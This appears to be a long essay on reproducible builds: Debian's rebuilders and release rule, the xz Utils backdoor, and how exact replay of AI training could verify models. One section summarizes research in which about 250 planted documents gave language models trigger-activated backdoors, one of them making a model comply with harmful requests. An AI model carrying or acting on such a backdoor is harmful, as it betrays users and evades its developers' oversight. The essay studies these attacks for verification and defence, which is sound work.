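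Distributions without such an archive are much harder to rebuild. According to notes from the 2025 summit in Reproducible Builds' *Collaborative Working Sessions*, Alpine Linux is hard to rebuild because its developers do not document the build environment and nobody archives its old packages. A rebuilder who considered running an archive for Alpine concluded that it was not feasible.

Denise Nanni and colleagues tested whether apps stay reproducible over time (Reproducible Builds, 2026). They tried to rebuild 18,904 app versions that F-Droid, a distributor of free Android apps, had already confirmed as reproducible. They managed to build 83% of them, and 94% of those still matched bit for bit, so about 78% of the versions were still reproducible. Missing dependencies caused 76% of the failed builds, and most of the losses came from files that had disappeared from the internet.

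A build recipe doesn't replace an archive either. Developers often publish a Dockerfile, a script that sets up a container with a program and everything it needs, but these scripts commonly install the newest version of a tool available when they run. Oreofe Solarin tested 2,000 projects with Dockerfiles, according to Reproducible Builds' report for February 2026. Only 56% of the projects produced a working image, and 2.7% of those images were bitwise reproducible without changes to the build setup.

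### One date for every tool

Gitian dealt with timestamps by giving every program in the build a false clock. Reproducible Builds (2015) specified a simpler method that September, an environment variable called `SOURCE_DATE_EPOCH`. It holds a date, usually that of the last change to the source, as the number of seconds since the start of 1970. Debian's tools take the date from the package's changelog. Any program that needs to write a date uses this value instead of the current time.

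U-Boot, a program that starts an operating system, prints its own build date when it runs. Its documentation gives the example of setting the variable to 1672531200, which makes U-Boot always print midnight on 1 January 2023. GCC also uses the variable for `__DATE__`, so Ines and Tomas would have got the same hash for *tidecalc* on different days if both had set it to the date of Ines's release. A 2017 revision described "clamping", in which a tool replaces only dates later than the variable's value, so a file from 2009 keeps its date while a file the build has just generated gets the fixed one.

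The variable works only in tools that read it. GCC, Clang, CMake and many others now do, but volunteers still find tools that don't, or that let the time affect their output in other ways. In July 2026 Chris Lamb added new problem types to the project's catalogue, including build dates written by the changelog tool towncrier and font files from FontForge that vary with the timezone. He also sent patches for both programs.

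### Finding the difference with diffoscope

When two builds don't match, a volunteer has to find out why. Bobbio wrote a tool to help, now called diffoscope, which unpacks both files and anything packed inside them. It translates compiled programs into readable instructions and narrows the mismatch down as far as it can. Tomas could have run it on the two copies of *tidecalc* and seen that a single digit in a date had changed.

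Sometimes diffoscope's report shows only a consequence of the difference. Many compiled programs contain a build ID, a hash that the linker computes from the program and its debugging information. Debian moves the debugging information to a separate package. If two builds differ only in that information, the shipped programs are identical except for their build IDs. Gevers (2026), writing for the release team, acknowledged that the report is of little help in this case, because the automated comparison doesn't cover the debugging packages.

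Debian accepts only identical bytes, but other researchers accept files that are not identical. Jens Dietrich, Spencer Sun and colleagues studied 12,180 popular releases from PyPI, the public collection of Python packages, according to the same July report by Reproducible Builds. Two automatic rebuilding tools reproduced only 15.4% and 19.1% of their packages byte for byte. The researchers' own program, daleq4py, applies fixed rules to both files before comparing them, and it judged 60.2% and 78.9% of the rebuilds from equivalent source to be equivalent. Users have to trust these rules, since a malicious change in anything the rules discard would pass.

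### Stress tests and checks of the shipped files

Debian's packages go through two kinds of test, which people often confuse. Since 2015 the servers at tests.reproducible-builds.org have run variance tests, which build each package twice and change the environment in between, for example the clock, the timezone and the computer's name. A tool called disorderfs also changes the order in which the files in a folder are listed. These tests find fragile packages, but they don't examine the file that users download, so a package would still pass if an attacker had altered that file.

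A newer service, reproduce.debian.net, has run since 2024. It recreates a package's original build environment from its `.buildinfo` file, compiles the source and compares the result with the copy Debian distributes. A package that embeds the name of its build folder may fail a variance test but can pass this one, because the rebuild uses the recorded folder. Gevers noted that some people call this the easy test, but he defended it because users care whether anyone can reproduce the programs on their computers.

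### One package, from Debian's server to a verdict

The service runs on rebuilderd, a program that the developer known as kpcyrd began in 2019. Its instructions use the Debian package *anarchism* as an example. The package is a long FAQ about anarchism, and because it contains only text, one build works on every type of processor. A rebuild goes as follows.

1. The rebuilderd program downloads Debian's list of packages, finds version 15.3-3 of *anarchism*, and adds it to its database with the status `UNKWN`, for unknown.
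2. It puts the package in a queue. A worker, which is usually a separate computer, takes the next job.
3. The worker downloads the package that Debian distributes and the matching `.buildinfo` file.
4. The worker starts debrebuild, which reads the list of installed packages. A second tool, debootsnap, finds those versions in the snapshot archive, and a third, mmdebstrap, installs them in a small, isolated Debian system.
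5. Debian's usual build program, sbuild, compiles the source inside that system.
6. The worker compares the new package with the distributed one. If every bit matches, the status becomes `GOOD`. Otherwise it becomes `BAD`, rebuilderd later tries again, and the operator can have diffoscope produce a report.

Packages without a `.buildinfo` file fail at the third step. kpcyrd's *rebuilderd debian buildinfo crawler*, which gathers these files for a rebuilderd instance, gives such a package a dummy link, so the download fails and rebuilderd marks the package as unreproducible. A `BAD` status is therefore weak evidence of an attack, and kpcyrd warns that a nondeterministic build is a more likely cause.

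### The figures for 2026

Levsen presented these results on 9 May 2026. Debian's current stable release is trixie, and its next release is code-named forky.

| Collection | Packages for any processor | Packages for amd64 (ordinary PCs) |
|---|---|---|
| forky | 98.3% | 97.2% |
| unstable, where new versions arrive | 98.0% | 97.6% |
| trixie | 91.7% | 95.6% |
| trixie security updates | 82.9% | 82.7% |
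| trixie backports (newer programs for the stable release) | 79.5% | 83.5% |

In forky, 419 source packages had failures in their processor-independent packages, and 512 had failures in their amd64 packages. Results were lower on two other processor types, at 91.1% for ppc64el and 91.6% for riscv64. But riscv64 had only 338 failing sources, fewer than amd64, so much of its shortfall is probably packages that nobody had yet rebuilt. The low figure for security updates comes from a small collection, with 17 failing sources in one column and 15 in the other, though these are the packages that users most need to install quickly.

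In a June 2026 copy of the variance test results for forky on amd64, Reproducible Builds counted 36,485 source packages, or 95.4%, as reproducible. That is lower than the share of shipped files that matched, as one would expect from a harder test. For trixie, the variance tests gave the higher figure, with 96.9% of packages passing in a copy from September 2025. The two services count differently, but a likely reason is that variance tests compile current source with current tools, while some of trixie's shipped files are years old and may have been built with tools that volunteers have since fixed.

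On 11 June, kpcyrd (2026) reported in *debian-repro-status 0.4.0 released* that every package in the basic container image of Debian's unstable version was reproducible. That image contains only a small selection of Debian's packages. On the computer Levsen showed in May, 60 of 2,268 packages were not reproducible.

### The rule of May 2026

New versions of packages first go into a collection called unstable. The release team's software then moves them to testing, which eventually becomes the next stable release. On 9 May 2026, this software began to block new packages that reproduce.debian.net could not reproduce, and packages already in testing that had been reproducible but no longer were. Paul Gevers announced the change the next day in Debian's *bits from the release team*, writing that "Debian must ship reproducible packages". Since 2017, Debian's policy had said only that packages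 should be reproducible.

The rule has several exceptions. A package that was already in testing and had never been reproducible can stay for now, and the release team does not yet treat the problem as serious enough to hold up a release. A maintainer who cannot fix a package can request an exception by filing a bug report that explains why. The release team currently exempts the small packages that make up Debian's installer, and it can ignore results for particular processor types.

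Levsen told his audience that reaching 100% was a political decision and "nothing technical". He proposed that Debian change its formal policy, allow listed exceptions at first, and perhaps make zero unreproducible packages the goal for the release after forky. He is partly right, because Debian could reach 100% by dropping the packages that fail. But in November 2025 kpcyrd gave the Linux kernel as an example of an unreproducible package, and Debian can't drop its kernel. Somebody has to solve the technical problem, or Debian has to keep an exception for the kernel.

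### How independent the rebuilders are

The new rule gives reproduce.debian.net a lot of power. Its main operator, Levsen, is a Debian member, so the service is only partly independent of the distributor. Its machines are separate from the ones that make the official packages, so an attacker would have to compromise both. Levsen asked his audience whether they wanted to put all their trust in him, and urged them to run their own instances.

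Few people have done so. Levsen counted five or six instances for Debian, about five for Arch Linux and one for Fedora. A March 2026 copy of the Debian Wiki's list of known instances has six numbered entries. Four have a public address: Levsen's, one run by someone at the company Visar Systems, one at the company Evolix, and one run by a person who gives only the name "cen". Of the other two, one has a name but no address, and one is blank.

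These operators also depend on the same software. Levsen and kpcyrd are both listed as uploaders of rebuilderd's Debian package, and an error in debrebuild could cause the same wrong result on every instance. kpcyrd (2025) recalled that the Qubes OS project ran a rebuilder with different software, starting in 2021. All Debian rebuilders also need the same old compilers from Debian's archive. If one of those compilers contained Thompson's attack, every instance would report `GOOD`.

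### What a user can enforce

*repro-threshold v0.1.0 released* (kpcyrd, 2025) announced a tool in November 2025 that lets users act on the rebuilders' results. A user chooses a list of rebuilders and a threshold, such as three out of five. Before apt, the program that installs Debian packages, installs a package, the tool fetches signed attestations from the rebuilders and stops the installation if fewer than three confirm that they reproduced the file. With that threshold, an attacker would have to control three of the chosen rebuilders as well as the source of the package. But if three rebuilders were offline, the user couldn't install anything.

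According to its instructions, repro-threshold is "very experimental", and nobody can yet run a normal Debian computer on reproducible packages alone, so users can list packages to "blindly trust". The rebuilders can also see which packages a user wants, a privacy problem that someone checking Tor Browser anonymously avoids. A strict user has to wait for several rebuilders to finish before installing a security fix, and about one in six of trixie's security packages had not passed in May.

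A threshold is only meaningful if different people run the rebuilders. The tool debian-repro-status shows how much of the software on a computer rebuilders have reproduced. While working on it, kpcyrd hesitated to display the number of parties, because a user might enter three rebuilder addresses, two of them run by the same person. Grouping addresses by domain name would catch only some of these cases, and in June 2026 kpcyrd was still asking for ideas.

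### Transparency logs

A rebuilder could also give different answers to different people. Levsen lists as future work a way to compare results through transparency logs. A transparency log is a public record that its operator can add to, but nobody can change or remove an entry without detection. The operator hashes each entry, then hashes those hashes in pairs, and repeats this until one hash remains, called the root. Changing any entry changes the root. The operator can prove that an entry is in a log of a million by supplying only about 20 hashes, one for each level. The operator signs each new root and can prove that the new log contains all of the old one.

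The programming language Go has used such a log since 2019. Its checksum database records the hash of each version of a module, a published package of source code, when someone first requests it. When the `go` command downloads a version that is new to a project, it normally checks the hash against the database and asks for the proof. If an author later replaces the code under the same version number, the check fails for the next person who downloads it. Google runs the database. If it showed someone a false entry, that person's signed root would be inconsistent with everyone else's, and the two roots together would prove that Google had shown people different logs.

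Go's log shows that everyone receives the same file, but not whether a binary came from its source. Go also enters its compiled toolchains in the log, so a rebuilder such as Andrew Ayer can tell which files to check. A Debian log could contain both the packages and the rebuilders' attestations. At present, an attacker with Debian's signing key could send one person an altered package that no rebuilder saw. If the person's computer refused packages missing from the log, the attacker would have to publish the altered package where rebuilders could find it.

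### Debian's methods applied to a training run

Debian's record is reliable largely because the build tool writes it during the build. A training framework could do the same by writing a manifest like those of Wieszcz-XIX when a run starts and adding the hash of the weights when it ends. If engineers reconstructed the record afterwards, they could easily miss a change, such as a library that a colleague upgraded halfway through the run.

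The record also needs an archive. F-Droid's experience suggests that old software libraries would soon go missing, and rebuilding a model also requires its whole training corpus. The developer in the earlier example, who removed 40,000 withdrawn documents, may have to delete its copies of them, and then nobody could rebuild the original model. An auditor may also need the old GPUs, which can't be downloaded from an archive.

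The difference between Debian's two tests matters as much for models. A developer might run a short training job twice, get identical weights, and announce that its training is reproducible. This would help find fragile code, but it wouldn't test the released model. To do that, an auditor has to rerun the training from the declared inputs and get weights with the same hash as the ones people download.

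Exceptions matter more in training because the steps depend on one another. The owner of the computer that Levsen showed could uninstall the 60 unreproducible packages and keep the rest. Suppose a developer can't replay 200 of a run's 80,957 steps, but publishes checkpoints from before and after the gap. An auditor can confirm every other step, more than 99% of the run, but the developer could have trained on anything in the gap, and nobody can remove the effects of those 200 steps from the final weights. The developer should therefore name the steps and give a reason, as Debian's maintainers must, because readers couldn't see the problem from a percentage alone.

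Debian began to block unreproducible packages only after nearly 13 years of work, when about 97% were already reproducible. The same rule in 2013 would have kept out roughly three quarters of its packages. The release team started with new packages and regressions, which avoided removing programs that people already used. A comparable first step for AI would be to expect developers who have released a replayable model to keep their later models replayable. Debian could enforce its rule because the release team controls what goes into the next release, whereas AI developers mostly distribute their own models. The drawback of waiting was that for nine years Debian's policy only recommended reproducible packages, and maintainers could ignore it without consequence.

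## The xz backdoor: a faithful build of malicious input

Debian's rebuilders check that a package was built from the source code Debian holds, but not where that source code came from. In early 2024 an attacker used this gap to put a backdoor into xz Utils, a set of file-compression tools that Linux distributions use to unpack source code.

### How the release differed from the repository

The developers of xz keep their code in a public Git repository, which records who made each change and when. For each release, a maintainer also packs the code into an archive, often called a tarball, and Debian and many other distributions build from that archive. Malka (2025), in *How NixOS and reproducible builds could have detected the xz backdoor*, attributes the backdoor to a maintainer who used the name Jia Tan. This person spent three years gaining the main developer's trust, partly by using other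 identities to complain that xz needed more maintainers.

Andres Freund, a database developer, found the backdoor after noticing that logging in to a Debian machine through ssh, the usual program for remote access, took about 0.8 seconds instead of 0.3. He first suspected Debian's package, then found that the backdoor was in the xz project's own releases. He published his findings on 29 March in *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise* (Freund, 2024).

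Most of the malicious code was in the public repository, disguised as compressed test files. The part that activated it was only in the archives for versions 5.6.0 and 5.6.1, in a script that helps set up the build. During a build, the script extracted the hidden code and added it to xz's library, liblzma. It did this only on 64-bit PCs running Linux, and only when someone was building a Debian-style or Red Hat-style package. Freund thought this last condition was probably there to hinder investigators. Debian and several other distributions had modified their ssh server so that it loaded liblzma, so the backdoor let the holder of a particular key run commands on the machine.

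### Why a rebuild would have matched

According to Debian's security advisory (Bonaccorso, 2024), the archives injected the code "at build time". A Debian rebuilder would have used the same archive and started a Debian package build, which was one of the conditions the script checked for. The script would have added the same code again, and the hashes would have matched. This is an inference from how the attack worked, but xz does compile consistently. Malka rebuilt it from 17 versions of the package collection of NixOS, a distribution that works much like Guix, and got identical bits every time. Debian's derivation claim would have been true even though one of the declared inputs was malicious.

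Gene (2024), a user replying to Arch Linux's warning about xz, noted that Arch's rebuild checks had marked the package as good. This is poor evidence that a rebuild misses the backdoor. According to an update to Arch Linux's *The xz package has been backdoored*, the malicious code never reached Arch's binaries, as far as the distribution knows, because the script ignored Arch's builds. Patrakov (2024) had checked this by comparing Arch's packages from before and after its fix. The library files differed, but disassembling them gave the same processor instructions. He thanked the reproducible-builds project for making the comparison so easy.

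Rebuilding also helped Debian limit the damage. Some of its security updates had been compiled in environments that contained the compromised xz, so the developer Vagrant Cascadian rebuilt a number of them. According to Reproducible Builds, everything Cascadian tested matched bit for bit. This is good evidence that the compromised xz had not altered those updates, provided that the rebuilds did not use the same xz.

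### Checking where the source came from

Within days, kpcyrd (2024), in *New supply-chain security tool*, argued that distributions that claim to build from source should use snapshots of the repository, not archives containing 25,000 lines of pre-generated script. Arch had already switched some packages. kpcyrd's tool, backseat-signed, checks whether a given snapshot is the source that Arch or Debian recorded for a package. If both recorded the same snapshot, reviewers know which code to read. However, the tool cannot find the right snapshot itself. kpcyrd also believed that Debian accepted whatever archives its maintainers uploaded.

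Bunk (2024) disagreed in the same discussion, insisting that Debian's preferred source was the release archive signed by the original developers. But Jia Tan had signed the malicious archives. In *Could the XZ backdoor have been detected*, a Debian developer who later audited the package points out that a valid signature proves only that some key signed the file. The audit also found that Debian has no system that forces a package's Git repository to match the files its maintainer uploads. The two differed for one xz package, but only by a few minutes in a changelog date.

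Developers have ordinary reasons for releasing archives that differ from their repositories. They add finished manuals and setup scripts so that people need fewer tools to compile the program. NixOS also used the archive because building xz from the repository requires a tool called autoconf, and building autoconf requires xz.

One remedy is to regenerate the archive from the repository and compare it with the published one. Josefsson (2025), in *Verified Reproducible Tarballs*, knew of nobody who did this regularly and independently. He wrote scripts that regenerated five of his own releases, which he had prepared with Guix so that others could repeat the process. He then tried xz 5.8.1, released a year after the attack, but gave up because he couldn't recreate the system on which the maintainer had prepared it. According to Reproducible Builds, he had earlier responded to the attack by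 publishing archives of his libntlm library that contained only source files.

Malka proposes compiling the program twice, once from the archive and once from the repository, and comparing the binaries, so that harmless differences such as an extra manual don't matter. With a normal version of xz, the two libraries were identical. With the malicious version they were also identical at first, because the attack did not run on NixOS. After Malka changed a setting so that it would run, the library from the archive was 258 kilobytes and the one from the repository was 210. The method therefore detects tampering only if the tampering affects the program in the environment used for the comparison.

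Either remedy could have exposed the activating script, but not the test files, which were also in the repository. Jia Tan had permission to change the repository and could have put the script there too. The archive and the snapshot would then have matched, and someone would have had to read the code and recognise the attack.

### Planted documents in a declared corpus

AI developers collect much of their training text from the web, where strangers can edit pages. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues tested how many planted documents it takes to give a language model a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when a prompt contains a certain trigger. Earlier researchers had assumed that an attacker must control a fixed share of the corpus, such as 0.1%, which would be an enormous amount of text for a large model.

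The team trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights from scratch, using about 20 tokens of text per weight. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and twice that amount. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 planted documents at random through the text and repeated each combination with three seeds, which made 72 models. Each planted document contained ordinary text, then the trigger, then random gibberish, to teach the model to write normally until it saw the trigger and then produce gibberish.

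They measured the effect with perplexity, a score that rises as text becomes less predictable, and counted a rise of more than 50 as a successful attack. With 250 planted documents, the rise exceeded 200 at every model size, but 100 were not enough. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.0035% of the training text for the 600-million-weight model and 0.00016% for the largest. The largest model trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but this did not protect it.

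The number of planted examples also mattered more than their share of the data when the team fine-tuned finished models (trained them a little further on a small, specialised dataset). In one test, the backdoor made Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct comply with harmful requests that it otherwise refused. Increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to how well the backdoor worked.

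Having 250 documents may not be enough for every backdoor or model. Producing gibberish is easy to measure, and more complicated behaviours may need more examples. The team did not test whether the backdoors survive the later training that turns a base model into an assistant. In a separate experiment with a backdoor that switched the model's output from English to German, further training on clean text slowly weakened the effect.

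Donaghy and colleagues cite this work to argue for exact replay, because cruder checks could miss a few documents that a developer added secretly. But if the planted documents are in the declared corpus, the replay will reproduce the backdoor, as a rebuild of xz would have done.

| How the malicious input gets in | Software | Training | What could expose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| During the build or run | Malicious code added on SolarWinds' build machine | A developer adds undeclared documents | Repeating the build or run from the declared inputs |
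| While someone prepares the inputs | The activating script in xz's archives | Someone adds documents while assembling the corpus | Preparing the inputs again from the original material |
| In the original material | The test files in xz's repository | A stranger plants text on a website before the developer collects it | Reading, searching or testing |

### Whether a corpus is source code

In the argument about Debian's archives, another participant quoted the GNU General Public License, which defines source code as "the preferred form of the work for making modifications to it". A training corpus meets this definition for some changes. For example, a developer who has to remove 40,000 withdrawn documents edits the corpus and trains again. But a developer who wants a model to answer more politely would normally fine-tune the existing weights, so the weights are the preferred form for that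 change.

A published corpus is usually more like xz's release archive than its repository, because scripts have generated it by removing duplicates, filtering out unwanted pages and mixing text from several sources. If a developer's derivation claim begins with the finished corpus, outsiders have to trust this preparation stage, which corresponds to the stage at which Jia Tan added the script that activated the backdoor. Auditors could rerun the preparation scripts on the raw pages and compare the hashes, if the developer kept the pages and is allowed to share them. This would catch a document that an employee secretly added during preparation, but not one that was already on a website.

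Reviewers can read a program's source code, but a person reading 250 words a minute for 2,000 hours a year would need about 10,000 years to read Open-1B's training text. The largest models train on trillions of tokens. If 250 of Open-1B's training documents were malicious, that would be one in every 1.3 million.

The xz case makes this contrast less sharp, because people can review open source code but may not look in the right file. The activating script was in a public archive for about a month before Freund published his findings, and he found it while investigating a slow login. Most of the malicious code was in compressed test files, which reviewers cannot read as text and may expect to be corrupt.

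Code is still much easier to investigate once somebody has found the suspicious part. Freund could trace what the script did and how it changed the library. Reading a strange document in a corpus doesn't reveal its effect on the weights. Finding that out takes an experiment, such as resuming training from a checkpoint saved before the model saw the document and leaving it out. Souly and colleagues did the reverse in the language-switching experiment, adding planted text when they resumed training of Pythia, an open model whose developers had published its checkpoints and optimizer states. A developer who publishes enough for auditors to replay a run also makes such experiments possible, although everything after the checkpoint has to be trained again.

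### Searching the corpus after a suspicion arises

Even if nobody can read a whole corpus in advance, people can search it later. Souly and colleagues point out that an attacker has to choose the planted documents first, while defenders can inspect the data and the model afterwards. If the developer published a hash of the corpus before any suspicion arose, the developer cannot delete the evidence unnoticed. An exact replay also shows that the corpus people are searching is the one that produced the weights, which the hash alone cannot show.

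Preserved files helped in the xz case too. The malicious archives were no longer on GitHub or the project's website when Malka tested his method, but he found a copy in NixOS's cache, so he could repeat the attack under controlled conditions.

But people need a reason to search, and a backdoored model may seem normal. Without the trigger, the models that Souly and colleagues fine-tuned performed about as well on standard tests as models without planted examples. Anyone who discovers the trigger can easily find the documents that contain it, but some attacks can't be traced this way. Souly and colleagues describe work by Bouaziz and others, who taught a model how to respond to particular prompts without including those prompts in its corpus, so searching for them would find nothing.

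Searching the training corpus later can still help a developer decide to withdraw the model and train a new one, a researcher find out how an attack worked, or a court decide who was responsible. It may be too late for a company that lets the model run commands on its computers today, because the attacker may use the backdoor before anyone suspects it. If the developer publishes only a hash of the corpus, outsiders cannot search the text until they are given it, though they can then confirm that it is the original.

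## Why repeated training runs differ, and two attempts to make them match

An exact replay can show that a published corpus produced a released model, but only if the auditor's run ends with the same weights as the original. Ordinary training runs differ, and Donaghy and colleagues note that even someone who follows an open-source model's published recipe exactly will get slightly different weights. Some of the variation comes from randomness that developers add on purpose and can record. The rest comes from the way computers do arithmetic and is much harder to control.

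### Randomness that developers choose

Besides choosing the initial weights and the order of the documents at random, many developers use dropout, which sets a random selection of the model's internal values to zero at each step so that the model doesn't depend too much on any of them. Developers of image models often randomly crop or flip the training pictures.

A developer can in principle make all these draws repeatable by publishing the run's seeds, because the same generator always produces the same numbers from the same seed.

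Using the same seed doesn't remove all the variation. Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024), in *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, trained the same models on three types of NVIDIA GPU, using the same software, the same seed and the libraries' deterministic settings. Repeated runs on one type of GPU matched exactly, but runs on different types produced different models. The training was deterministic, meaning that it gave the same result every time on the same machine and software, but it was not bitwise reproducible, which would also require the same bits on different hardware.

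### One sum with two answers

Computers keep a fixed number of digits for each number and round after every operation. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits and has to add 100, 0.4 and 0.4.

- If it computes (100 + 0.4) + 0.4, the first sum is 100.4, which it rounds to 100. Adding the other 0.4 gives 100 again.
- If it computes 100 + (0.4 + 0.4), the first sum is 0.8. Adding 100 gives 100.8, which it rounds to 101.

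Real computers do the same in binary, using a format called floating point. The 32-bit version keeps about seven decimal digits and the 16-bit version about three. Srivastava and colleagues give the example of adding 10.02, 13.162813186645508 and 0.2. In 32 bits, adding them in that order gives about 23.3828144, while swapping the last two gives 23.3828125.

That tiny difference can grow when the program stores the result in 16 bits. The nearest values in that format are 23.375 and 23.390625, and the halfway point between them is 23.3828125. One sum is just above halfway and rounds up, while the other is exactly halfway and the tie-breaking rule rounds it down. Rounding makes the gap between the two results about 8,000 times larger.

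### Where the differences come from

Matrix multiplication, which makes up most of the computation in training, consists of long sums of products. A GPU runs thousands of threads at once. Each thread adds up part of a sum, and the GPU then combines the partial sums. The three GPU types that Srivastava and colleagues used have 3,840, 4,352 and 10,752 cores, so software divides the work differently on each. The types also differ in how long threads wait for data from memory, which changes the order in which groups of threads run. In some routines, each thread adds its part to a shared total as soon as it finishes, which is called an atomic addition, so the order of the additions can change even between two runs on the same GPU.

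Two GPUs of different designs can add the same numbers in the same order and still get different bits. GPUs have special units for matrix multiplication, which NVIDIA calls tensor cores. According to *Hawkeye* (2026), these units add numbers in structures and intermediate formats that depend on the hardware design. Rhyner, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *CertiSum*, note that manufacturers also round the intermediate results of low-precision multiplications differently.

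Processors also have two ways to compute a × b + c. They can multiply, round, add and round again, or they can use a fused multiply-add, which rounds only once, at the end. On the three-digit machine, 1.23 × 4.56 is 5.6088, which rounds to 5.61, and subtracting 5.60 leaves 0.01. The fused version subtracts 5.60 from the full product and gets 0.0088. Donaghy and colleagues point out that compilers choose between the two methods differently for different hardware.

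Hardware also differs in how it handles subnormal numbers, which are so close to zero that the computer can store them only with reduced precision. In the 32-bit format, they are smaller in magnitude than about 1.2 × 10⁻³⁸. Calculating with them is slow. Apple's GPUs replace them with zero, while CPUs and NVIDIA's GPUs keep them by default.

Even the deliberate randomness depends on hardware, because CPUs, NVIDIA GPUs and Apple GPUs each have their own generator and draw different numbers from the same seed. Srivastava and colleagues also found differences among NVIDIA's own GPUs when they used PyTorch, a widely used training framework, to generate random integers from the same seed on five types. Lists of up to 40,960 integers were identical. At 40,961 the T40, an older type, gave a different list, and at 69,633 a second type did too, because the generator divides long lists among parallel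 threads. GPT-2, one of their test models, used lists this long for dropout.

Libraries can also change how they calculate from one run to the next. NVIDIA's cuDNN, a library of neural network operations, times several algorithms while the program runs and picks the fastest. Because the timings vary, it may pick a different algorithm in the next run, which adds the numbers in a different order. Developers can turn this feature off.

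The number of GPUs matters as well. In a typical data loader, each worker reads its own share of the files and shuffles them with its own random generator. If a developer trains on four GPUs and an auditor repeats the run on two, each worker's share is twice as large, and the batches contain different documents. This changes the training much more than rounding does. PyTorch's *Bringing Elastically Deterministic Data Loading to TorchTitan with Zephon* (2026) presents a loader that keeps the batches identical for any number of GPUs, as long as the data recipe doesn't change.

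After each worker computes its gradient, the machines add the gradients together over a network. NVIDIA's communication library, NCCL, chooses the method, and with it the order of addition, based on message size, the number of GPUs and the network layout. To measure the effect of changing layouts, Rhyner and colleagues trained an 8-billion-weight model for 200 steps in a 4-bit number format and moved the run from one GPU to four after step 40. With ordinary rounding, the loss differed from that of an uninterrupted run at step 41, and the gap later reached 4.2%. When they stopped and resumed the run on one GPU, the loss matched exactly.

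These effects also occur after training. According to Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a finished model can give different answers to the same prompt even when the software always picks the most probable next token.

### How far one changed bit can spread

Each training step starts from the results of the previous one, so a difference can grow, unlike a wrong date in a compiled program, which stays where the compiler put it. Summers and Dinneen (2021), in *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, measured this with a small image classifier. They trained it once with every source of variation fixed, then again after changing one weight in the first layer by the smallest amount the 32-bit format allows, for example from −0.0066514308 to −0.0066514313.

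| Passes through the training data | Accuracy of one run | Accuracy of the other | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25.74% | 25.56% | 0.18 |
| 2 | 33.45% | 31.12% | 2.33 |
| 3 | 41.27% | 30.85% | 10.42 |
| 500 (end of training) | 90.12% | 90.0% | 0.12 |

The accuracies converged again by the end, but the models still differed. Summers and Dinneen trained 100 models for each source of variation and compared them in pairs. When only cuDNN's choices varied, causing rounding differences, two finished models disagreed on 10.5% of the test images, compared with 10.7% when only the initial weights varied.

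Differences can also begin partway through training. When the researchers trained the models identically for 50 passes and only then let something vary, the finished models differed almost as much as when it varied from the start. An auditor therefore can't assume that a small rounding difference late in a run is harmless.

This classifier learned to sort 50,000 small images into ten categories, and there is no reason to expect the same percentages from a large language model. The instability also requires more than one layer, since single-layer models stayed close together after a one-bit change. The size of the difference doesn't matter to an auditor who compares hashes, though, because any difference changes the hash.

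### Recording the random draws

For *Towards Training Reproducible Deep Learning Models* (2022), Chen, Wen and colleagues, most of whom worked at the technology company Huawei, interviewed 20 of its developers and researchers. The interviewees knew about seeds but were reluctant to fix them. Those who tested software wanted the randomness because it exposed more faults, although they then struggled to reproduce them. Others feared that a fixed seed would give them a worse model.

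The researchers therefore left the draws random and recorded them. A small library intercepts the training program's requests to the operating system for random bytes. It saves the bytes in the first run and returns them in the second. Gitian's clock tool, libfaketime, similarly intercepted requests for the time.

This deals with the deliberate randomness but not with rounding. To find the remaining causes, the researchers listed every library function a training run called and checked the list against NVIDIA's record of functions whose results vary between runs. They replaced those functions with deterministic versions and reran the pair, repeating this until the results matched or they found a cause that nobody had fixed. In their worked example, the cause was a function that used atomic additions.

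They applied the method to six open-source image classifiers and a commercial model that Huawei used to forecast energy consumption in systems with tens of millions of customers. All six classifiers gave matching results with the standard patches. The commercial model did not, because it used a summing function that those patches did not cover, but its results matched after the researchers added an experimental patch.

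The method made training 24% to 114% longer. The largest classifier took about 15 hours instead of 7. Almost all the delay came from the deterministic functions, which do less of their work in parallel. The recording had no measurable effect on speed, and the files of saved bytes were 13 to 38 kilobytes. An auditor could treat such a file as a declared input, like the optimization profile that Schoen and Perry suggested publishing for Firefox.

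They define a model as reproducible if a second run gives the same results on the same tests. They compared accuracy, individual predictions and the loss during training. Matching on all of these is strong evidence that the weights also matched. But checking a derivation claim calls for a hash of the weights, because a developer who had secretly added a few documents to one run might still get the same answers on a small test set.

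The method was also limited to one platform at a time. All the GPU experiments used the same GPU model, and each pair of runs used the same software versions. An auditor with a different GPU would still get different rounding.

Chen and colleagues also found that a list of software versions can omit a detail that affects the results of training. Keras is a set of simplified commands for the TensorFlow framework, and programmers could load it either separately or as part of TensorFlow. With newer versions of Keras, each method gave repeatable results, but the two methods' results differed. An auditor with the right versions of everything could therefore fail to match the developer's model because one line of the program loaded Keras differently.

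### Matching results on different GPUs

Srivastava and colleagues wanted an auditor to be able to use a different type of GPU from the one used in the original training. They imagined a company that pays a service to train a model and later suspects the service of adding data, planting a backdoor or cutting the training short. The company asks an auditor to repeat the training. If the auditor needed the same type of GPU as the service, the company would have few auditors to choose from.

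They observed that rounding differences first appear in the last digits, so if both parties calculate with extra digits and then drop them, most of the differences disappear. Some survive, because two nearly equal results can lie on opposite sides of a rounding boundary. Suppose both parties round to two decimal places. The trainer's GPU computes 2.34501 and rounds it to 2.35, while the auditor's computes 2.34499 and rounds it to 2.34. The trainer therefore keeps a log of rounding directions for the auditor to follow.

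1. The trainer trains in 64-bit arithmetic, although the client wants a 32-bit model.
2. After each layer's calculation, both when the model makes its predictions and when the code works out the gradients, the trainer rounds the results to 32 bits.
3. For each result near a boundary, the trainer writes "up" or "down" in the log. For all the others, the trainer writes "ignore".
4. At regular intervals, the trainer hashes the weights.
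5. The auditor repeats the training from the same data, settings and random numbers, also in 64-bit arithmetic. If the auditor's GPU would round a result up and the log says "down", the auditor rounds it down, and vice versa.

The "ignore" entries prevent a different mistake, which can happen when a result is very close to a rounded value. If the trainer computes 2.34001 and the auditor computes 2.33999, the trainer rounds down to 2.34 and the auditor rounds up to 2.34. An auditor who copied the trainer's "down" would get 2.33. The trainer therefore records a direction only if the result is further than a set threshold from the value it rounds to, and otherwise records "ignore". The researchers chose a threshold for each kind of layer by comparing results from different GPUs.

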